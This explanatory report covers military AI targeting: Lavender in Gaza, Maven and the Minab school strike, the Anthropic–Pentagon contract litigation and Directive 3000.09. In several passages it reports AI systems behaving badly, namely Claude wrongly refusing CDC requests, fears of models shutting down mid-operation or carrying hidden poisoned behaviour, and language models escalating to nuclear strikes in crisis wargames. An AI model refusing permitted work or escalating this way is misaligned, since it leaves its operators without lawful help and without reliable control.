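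The error rate came from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to act on Lavender's list without examining the intelligence behind each name. If the sample contained 300 names and 30 were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly have been from 7 to 14 percent, or about 2,600 to 5,100 people on a list of 37,000.

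Even that range depends on the threshold having stayed at the level used in the check. The check also measured affiliation with Hamas, which runs a government as well as an armed wing, so a "correct" result could include someone whom the army had no right to attack. Nobody outside the Israeli military has audited the figure.

B. said he spent his 20 seconds checking that the target was a man, because the militant groups have no women in their armed wings. This check could not catch what he called the most common mistake, when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. A separate program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered his family home, and the air force often bombed the house at night. Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save its more expensive weapons.

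Many of the civilian deaths that the officers described would have occurred even if Lavender had made no mistakes, because commanders chose to attack junior militants at home and set the number of civilians each attack was allowed to kill. According to the officers, the same limit applied to every junior militant, regardless of his individual importance. Proportionality requires a judgement about each particular attack, so a fixed number could at most be an upper limit, and somebody would still have to judge each attack that fell within it.

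Some of the six defended relying on the software. One argued that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior fighter and must accept some errors. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B.'s point about grief and judgement is reasonable, but people in the same grieving army also decided where to set the threshold.

The accounts differ on how long the practice lasted. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, but others said the army approved full reliance on Lavender only about two weeks into the war and expanded the list after that.

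### The Israeli denial and later reporting

The IDF rejects the investigation's central claims. It told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants who could be attacked. It told +972 that an analyst must independently verify each target, and that officers individually assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each attack. In June 2024, it said publicly that its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes".

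Elliott (2024) argues in *Expedient or Reckless?* that both accounts could be largely true, because the IDF describes how officers should use the tools and the six officers describe how they did use them. He also doubts that careful review was possible at the pace of the first days. The air force said it had struck 3,600 targets in about 100 hours, or 36 an hour. If ten military lawyers were reviewing targets at any one time, as Elliott guesses, each would have had about 17 minutes per target.

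That calculation is rough because the army had examined some of those targets before the war. A former US military lawyer who replied to Elliott objected that armies do not need a lawyer to review every target, and that unnamed sources deserve more caution. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, has said that lawyers and commanders sometimes rejected targets that the software proposed.

The Washington Post's investigation, based on accounts from more than a dozen people and some documents, is the most substantial later check. The Post confirmed that Lavender scores people by their likelihood of belonging to a militant group. Two people said that before the war, officers needed two pieces of evidence from human analysis to support a Lavender prediction, and that the army reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier said poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people without any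 such evidence, and another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male.

The length of the reviews remains in dispute. The Post reported that vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Post's article in suggesting that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. The article does not fully support that conclusion, because it also describes attacks made after checking only the target's sex. Reviews probably varied widely by unit, week and the target's rank, and nobody has published figures showing how many were short.

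The claim about civilian deaths is better supported. The Israeli organisation Breaking the Silence, citing numerous soldiers' testimonies, said the IDF accepted about 15 civilian deaths for a low-level Hamas member, and The New York Times reported 20. Mimran said that in 2014 the IDF had accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. However, some of the same soldiers may have spoken to more than one organisation, and the IDF maintains that its assessments follow the law.

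According to the Post, senior commanders could not tell from intelligence reports whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. This made it hard for them to correct for the software's weaknesses, such as the errors in interpreting Arabic slang that an internal audit had found in some programs.

Officers also used simple software to estimate how many civilians a bomb would hit. One soldier's unit divided the number of people in a district, estimated from phones connecting to a nearby mast, by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 percent or less, the software showed a green light and a commander could consider bombing. For a building that normally houses 40 people in a district that is 20 percent occupied, the method gives an estimate of eight people, but all 40 could have stayed while their neighbours left. The phone count also misses children without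 phones and anyone whose battery has run out.

The IDF argues that its tools have made targeting more accurate and reduced civilian harm. Image recognition that finds a rocket launcher buried in a field could do so. But the IDF has not published error rates, or a comparison with strikes planned without the software, that would let outsiders test the claim. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the tools did more for speed than for accuracy. Mimran, who thinks Western armies must adopt such tools, called them a "game-changer" for speed but doubted that they had improved quality.

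Soldiers give further testimony about the army's methods in the documentary *Naza*, which won a jury prize in Venice in September 2026. One of its directors, Yuval Abraham, also wrote the original investigation, so the film is not an independent check on it.

Few people appear to have faced consequences. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a strongly partisan article from Turkey's state broadcaster, summarises a later +972 investigation. It reports that by August 2026 the Israeli military had examined only about 150 cases from tens of thousands of attacks, and that no senior officer had stood trial. It also gives 20 seconds as the average review time, but that figure originally came from one officer describing his own work.

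### Why a small error rate can mark many civilians

Software can classify nearly everyone correctly and still produce a list with many civilians on it, because civilians greatly outnumber fighters. As an illustration, not an estimate of Lavender's performance, suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters, and a classifier identifies 90 percent of the fighters and clears 99 percent of everyone else.

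Fighters marked: 30,000 × 0.90 = 27,000

Others marked: 970,000 × 0.01 = 9,700

Share of the list who are not fighters: 9,700 / (27,000 + 9,700) = 26%

The classifier is wrong about only 1 percent of non-fighters, but about 26 percent of the people it marks are not fighters. Patriot's alarms in 2003 had the same problem. An army could therefore report "99 percent accuracy" when the error rate among the people marked is much higher. The 90 percent that the Israeli officers described refers instead to the people already on the list. To match that figure while still catching 27,000 fighters, the classifier in this example could mark no more than 3,000 non-fighters, so it would have to clear 99.7 percent of all non-fighters.

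Lowering the threshold catches more fighters but usually adds civilians faster. The figures below are invented too.

| Threshold | Fighters caught | Others cleared | Fighters marked | Others marked | Share of list who are not fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 99.7% | 24,000 | 2,910 | 11% |
| Medium | 90% | 99% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| Low | 95% | 97% | 28,500 | 29,100 | 51% |

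Lowering the threshold from medium to low adds 1,500 fighters and 19,400 other people, so 93 percent of the new names are mistakes. If Israeli officers lowered Lavender's threshold when they ran out of targets, as B. said, the error rate among the added people was probably well above the 10 percent found in the earlier sample.

Careful human review could correct many of these errors. If reviewers in the medium case removed 80 percent of the people marked by mistake and kept all the fighters, 1,940 non-fighters would remain, about 7 percent of the list. Checking only that each target is male would remove any women but leave every wrongly marked man.

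### How well people catch the software's mistakes

Reviewers must also be willing to disagree with the software. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this willingness in about 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which part of the aircraft was hidden.

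In most rounds, participants then received advice from a supposed teammate and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the teammate as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. Among those advised by AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20 percent chance of switching. The chance was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much. People who had done well in practice also switched less often. After AI advice, those with a perfect practice score changed their answers 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent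 for those who had got every practice picture wrong.

However, the main measure was whether people switched after receiving advice, and switching is a good decision when the advice is correct. The participants were members of the public doing one quick visual task with no lives at stake. An intelligence officer, by contrast, may review dozens of people a day, using phone records instead of pictures, while superiors demand more targets.

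Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the correct answer was visible, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. Counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups raised the estimates to about 8 and 18 percent.

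The cadets also switched almost twice as often after advice from a well-tested teammate as after advice from one still in testing, while the comparison group made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment cannot show this because the cadets had also done much better in the practice rounds and the researchers surveyed the two groups three years apart.

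The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this apparent sign of serious under-trust looks unreliable. The analysis seems to count trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer, so the cadet had nothing to reject. It includes 516 trials, nearly all of the roughly 524 expected from 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of those rounds.

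Training people to distrust software in general would be a poor solution, because rejecting good advice can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew disregarded correct information from the ship's combat system.

Good average performance can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues review earlier research that found more automation bias when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This fits B.'s account that officers checked Lavender's results at first and largely stopped once it seemed to be right most of the time.

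The experiments tested only whether people follow wrong advice. Automation bias can also make people miss a problem when the software gives no warning, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003 when their alarms stopped working. Officials describe a similar mistake before a US missile strike on an Iranian school in 2026.

### The school at Minab

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the air campaign that began on 28 February 2026. They planned the campaign with the help of the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines data from more than 150 sources and helps staff find, rank and assign targets. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, an Army unit using Maven needed only about 20 people to match a targeting team that had more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Anthropic's language model Claude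 was reportedly also used in the Iran campaign, while the company and the Department of Defense disputed the terms of its use.

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of the department's internal investigation. The report relies on unnamed officials because the department has not released the findings.

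The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound in Iran. Satellite images show that by 2017 it had separate entrances and was walled off from the base, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. In 2026 that database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff fed this record into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven recommended the school as a target for the first day.

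Several later steps could have exposed the mistake. In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of targets, but with Maven they did much of the work in minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The investigators did not establish why the staff expected this. Palantir denies that it was responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

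The department had also cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, reducing Central Command's team from ten people to one. These specialists map schools, hospitals and homes near a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Their review was optional but had become routine in recent years. None of them looked at the Minab site, and it is unclear whether they would have recognised the school.

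Officials therefore named overreliance on AI as one cause among several. Overreliance concerns how people used Maven, and no published finding shows that its AI malfunctioned or misidentified the building. Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* finds no evidence in the reporting that AI independently decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people made the final decisions about what to strike. No published finding appears to link Claude to a mistaken strike.

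The original error was an old record, which could have misled planners without any AI. But the speed of the process probably made it more dangerous. An analyst with several hours might have checked a recent satellite image, although nobody had corrected the record during years of slower procedures.

After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said that these had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that AI can help prevent such mistakes if it checks records against other sources. But the features could also strengthen the expectation that misled staff in February. Before planners could rely on the absence of a flag, someone would need to measure how many outdated records the features miss.

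In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack at Minab and in the town of Lamerd, where another strike killed 22 people. No published finding appears to connect AI with the Lamerd strike. The mission's report is not binding, though prosecutors could use it as evidence. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the White House dismissed the report and replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

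Relying on Maven would not excuse the people who planned and approved the attack. Identifying who failed to verify the target is difficult because the analyst who saw the changes, the staff who maintained the database and the officers who approved the strike each had only part of the information. A court would need the records of who saw what, which the department still holds. As of 21 September 2026, the department had not released its investigation or publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

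## Anthropic's contract limits and the Pentagon's response

The American company Anthropic let the Department of Defense use its language model Claude for intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Terms in a supplier's contract or licence that forbid certain uses of its AI model are called use restrictions. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions in February 2026, the department barred it from defence work. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether that was legal.

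### From a $200 million agreement to exclusion

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail what followed. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two restrictions already applied, and the Pentagon seemed untroubled by them. It also gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

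That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department now wanted a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Amodei refused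 in a public statement on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing the department and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours, as the Associated Press reported in *Judge* (2026).

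Hegseth signed the formal designations under two statutes on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, though the military was still using Claude in the Iran campaign.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges to an order under section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

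| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on defence procurement | 41 U.S.C. 4713, from a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
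| Case | No. 26-cv-01996, San Francisco | No. 26-1049, D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert attacks, not open disagreement over contract terms. She also found little evidence of danger. The government's whole analysis was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and the government stopped defending Michael's claim. It argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before delivery. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the department tests each new version and decides when to install it.

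Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress and the department's own regulations required. His notices to congressional committees did not discuss any milder measures, and the risk assessment came from the wrong under secretary.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memorandum, written one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome, complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government admitted had no basis in statute. The department could still stop buying Claude.

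Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic had acknowledged that it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and the judges held that this training manipulates the product's design and operation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but they said those intentions did not matter under section 4713.

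That reading covers a great deal of ordinary software. The National Law Review points out that it could apply to a company that can cut off a nonpaying customer or send out an update. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar objection in her dissent. She would limit "otherwise manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts like the others in its list, which include sabotage and malicious tampering. Under a broader reading, the government could exclude any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked.

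Henderson's reading gives the word "maliciously" a separate meaning. If every deliberate change to a product is manipulation, Congress had no need to mention malicious changes separately. The majority's best textual point is the contrast with section 3252, which was already law in 2018. In the later statute, Congress wrote "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert", and those choices would mean little if both statutes required hostility.

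The majority said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions about section 3252. The statutes explain part of the disagreement, but the two courts also differed on the Constitution. The majority thought the contract dispute had caused the exclusion, because the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy. It also accepted that the department needed to act first and hear objections later, whereas Lin saw no urgency. These differences may partly reflect what each court was reviewing. Lin was reviewing a ban across the whole government and an order to private companies to boycott Anthropic, and a contract dispute does not explain either well. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from the department's own supply chain.

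On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December, the court did not appear to have ruled on the request.

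The section 4713 exclusion remains in effect. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a television interview from 20 November in which Michael said that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two refusals in the court record.

### Whether Claude is too unreliable to choose targets

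Amodei told the department that one reason for refusing to allow Claude's use in autonomous weapons was that it was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He said this judgement came from Anthropic's training and testing of its models. In an email on 15 January, he referred to the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

Lin's order reports no test results to support Amodei's claim, such as an error rate for identifying targets or a comparison with human crews, and Lin did not have to decide whether the claim was right. It therefore rests mostly on Anthropic's word. Anthropic knows its models better than anyone, and it was putting a large contract at risk. But its objection was not only technical, since it also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

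A useful test would give the model realistic sensor data containing military vehicles, civilian vehicles and decoys, and count how often it chose to attack the wrong target. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 would again take about 3,000 trials without a wrongful attack. The trials would have to be repeated for every new model, because Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and instead trains a complete replacement.

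No such results seem to be public for any large language model. Nobody has therefore shown that Claude is safe for this use, although the lack of results doesn't prove that it would fail. Whoever wants to let Claude fire weapons should have to show that it is safe. Amodei's claim is well supported if it means that evidence for relying on Claude is missing, but much less so if it means that tests have found Claude incapable. The claim also concerned the models of early 2026, and later models would need their own tests.

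Critics of military AI also often cite crisis simulations in which language models play the leaders of rival countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models each run eight imaginary nations over 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could choose from a list of actions ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set newer models against each other, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of his 21 games.

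These experiments measure which option a model picks from a written menu in a fictional scenario. A model may behave differently if it treats the scenario as a game, and the menu and rules can make escalation more or less attractive. A high rate of nuclear use is also hard to interpret without knowing what people would do in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) made that comparison with 214 national security experts and a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they changed significantly when the scenario changed.

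The simulations are therefore a good reason not to let a language model advise on a nuclear crisis without much more testing. They provide almost no evidence about whether a model can tell a tank from a tractor, which depends on sensors, training images and decoys.

### The government's case

The government argues that the decision was not Amodei's to make, even if he was right about Claude. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's board. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* describes a brief that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed in support of the government. In it, the institute argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

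The practical argument is that a commander has to know a tool will work. Michael told Lin's court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to phone them in real time for permission to cross one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that the company wanted any other say in operations. But a missile-defence crew with a minute to decide could not rely on a phone call, and the arrangement would be ill-suited to an air campaign.

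Refusals are a problem too. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the issue. If a model wrongly refused one request in 1,000 and military staff made 5,000 requests a day, it would wrongly refuse about five a day, and nobody could predict which ones. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

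Testing can reduce this danger. An installed model does not change, so the department can try thousands of realistic requests and see which ones it refuses. Testing is much less effective against deliberately hidden behaviour, which might appear only in circumstances the testers never thought of. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too vast and opaque for the department to evaluate as it would hardware. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

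But the opacity of AI models is also one of the best arguments for Anthropic's restriction. If the department cannot find out by testing whether a model will refuse a lawful order, it will have as much trouble finding out whether the model will attack a school bus.

The democratic argument is strong, but it justifies only changing suppliers, not a boycott. Anthropic could decline to supply its own model for autonomous weapons, but it could not stop the department from building them with other suppliers. According to MeriTalk, Michael said in June that the move to other suppliers was about two-thirds complete, with OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini going onto classified networks. The argument would be stronger if the few companies able to build the best models all imposed the same limit, because private firms would then be setting military policy in practice. But Hegseth told Anthropic that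 other suppliers had never raised its concerns.

"All lawful uses" also gives limited protection, because it rules out only what some law already forbids. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the department wrote and can change. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

### What other suppliers accepted

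OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but tried to limit it. Part of its contract, published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), bars the department from using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen it. The wording still forbids less than Anthropic's did, because it lets the department use the models to direct any autonomous weapon for which those rules do not require human control.

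OpenAI relied more on how it would deliver the models. They were to run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI would operate safety software alongside them, and employees with security clearances would be involved. In an internal message that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater". The layer does give OpenAI some chance of noticing misuse, which Anthropic does not have with its government models. But it also gives OpenAI more of the continuing control that the department said it feared from Anthropic.

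Google's agreement for classified work allows any lawful government purpose, according to press reports from April 2026. It reportedly adds that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. If those reports are right, the restriction is a statement of principle that the Pentagon would largely interpret for itself.

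Microsoft has gone further than any of these companies in enforcing a restriction against a military customer. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It said it had found evidence in its own business records that supported parts of the reporting, and that it had not read the customer's data.

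The withdrawal showed that a supplier can act against a powerful customer, but it was late and partial. Microsoft acted after journalists had told it where to look, and by then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

Meta's licence for its Llama models applies the same kind of restriction to infrastructure. Anyone who accepts the licence can download Llama and run it on their own computers. The accompanying policy forbids activities that risk death or injury, including military uses and the "operation of critical infrastructure". In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, but not for ordinary power companies. A utility would clearly break the policy by letting Llama open circuit breakers, but probably not by using it to summarise outage reports. It is less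 clear whether the policy forbids a tool that recommends switching plans.

### Enforcement on a customer's own network

A supplier's ability to enforce a restriction depends largely on whose computers run the model. Microsoft could switch off Unit 8200's services because they ran in its own data centres. Earlier in 2025, it had acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

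Anthropic supplies Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security agencies, to the Pentagon or a contractor. After that, Anthropic cannot read the requests, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring program gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot block anything. Lin therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

That and the D.C. Circuit's finding that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude can both be true, because a contract is separate from a trained refusal. The contract covers whatever the two sides wrote into it but cannot stop anyone by itself. A refusal learned in training remains part of the model on the customer's network and works without the supplier's involvement, but it covers only what the model recognises and may not match the contract.

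Suppose an officer asks Claude to rank 40 vehicles in a video by how likely each is to be a rocket launcher. Anthropic's terms would allow an analyst to request this ranking before a human review. But if another program automatically fires at the top-ranked vehicle, the same request has become part of an autonomous weapon. Claude may not be able to tell from the request which is happening. A model trained to allow such rankings could not enforce the ban on these weapons, but refusing them all would make it useless to the analyst.

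The contract might still deter the officer's superiors, but only if Anthropic could find out about a breach. The evidence would be on a classified network, so the company would probably depend on a leak or an official admission. It could then sue or refuse to supply the next model, but the old one would keep running in the meantime.

Meta has even less control over Llama, because it may not know who has downloaded the model. By 2024, researchers linked to China's armed forces had adapted an early version for military use, although its licence prohibited this. A power company could run Llama in a control room for years without Meta noticing. The restriction might matter more after an accident, when a regulator or court could ask why the utility had ignored its supplier's warning. Anthropic's policy also serves as a warning, since it describes the forbidden uses partly as ones for which Claude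 "is not ready".

Someone with access to the customer's network could check far more than a supplier can. The department could keep records linking each of Claude's answers to what people or other software did with it, and let its inspector general or cleared congressional staff examine them. In the example of the 40 vehicles, those records would show whether anyone had looked at the ranking before the weapon fired.

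## United States rules on autonomous weapons

The main US rule on autonomous weapons, whoever supplies the software, is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It sets out what designers, testers and senior officials must do before an autonomous weapon reaches the troops, but it leaves them considerable discretion and does not ban any type of weapon.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

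The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they are lethal. It leaves out cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not itself a weapon. Maven, which recommends targets but does not fire at them, therefore seems to fall outside it.

The directive requires weapons within its scope to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander might satisfy the requirement by sending a drone into a particular valley for 30 minutes to attack armoured vehicles. If the drone could not keep to that area and time, it would have to break off or ask for instructions. But it could still mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle while staying within both limits. Preventing that error depends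 on testing and on the commander's choice of valley.

Most weapons that choose their own targets need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering (currently Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check the design, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition reviews the weapon instead of Michael. The three officials check the test results, training, monitoring and completed legal review, and whether engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

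An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. A weapon also needs one if it starts choosing its own targets after an update, which some Ukrainian drone makers plan for their products. It is less clear whether retraining a model every few weeks to recognise new camouflage would count as a substantial change.

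Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or other crewed platforms against attacks by equipment such as missiles, when the attacks are too fast or too numerous for people to handle
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment
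- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify under the second exemption. There are good reasons to exempt missile defence, but Patriot's record in 2003 shows that a defensive, supervised weapon can kill friendly airmen. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's testing requirements.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of one of the officials who conduct it. The waiver clause sets no time limit. It does not mention the testing requirements, so a weapon that skips the review would apparently still have to be tested.

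Those duties include trials against an adapting enemy, checks for unexpected behaviour and repeated tests against cyberattack. If engineers change the software after the first operational tests, they must show that critical safety features still work. The directive calls for "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements and makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing the thresholds, but it does not set a maximum failure rate. Without one, nobody can say whether a weapon needs 300 successful trials or 3,000.

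Outsiders can see little of how the department applies these rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional research report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review in the review's first seven years. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the department's Responsible AI guidelines, which overlap with the directive. It had questioned one official from each of ten AI projects, out of more than 300. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The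 directive requires some form of this monitoring for weapons. Some projects were at an early stage, and the sample was too small to represent all the projects. But the office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

### Pressure to change the directive in 2026

The department can rewrite this policy without asking Congress. At a Senate hearing on 19 May, Senator Joni Ernst asked Michael whether the policy was keeping pace with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields uncrewed weapons. The department wanted to raise the group's budget from $225 million in 2026 to about $55 billion in 2027.

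Michael answered that the directive "absolutely needs updating", The Cipher Brief reported. He cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war in Iran. His two examples were machines that hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and interceptors in space that might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. He wanted rules that distinguish levels of risk and change more often. His examples support treating some weapons differently, which the directive already does. Michael did not name a weapon that it had delayed or blocked.

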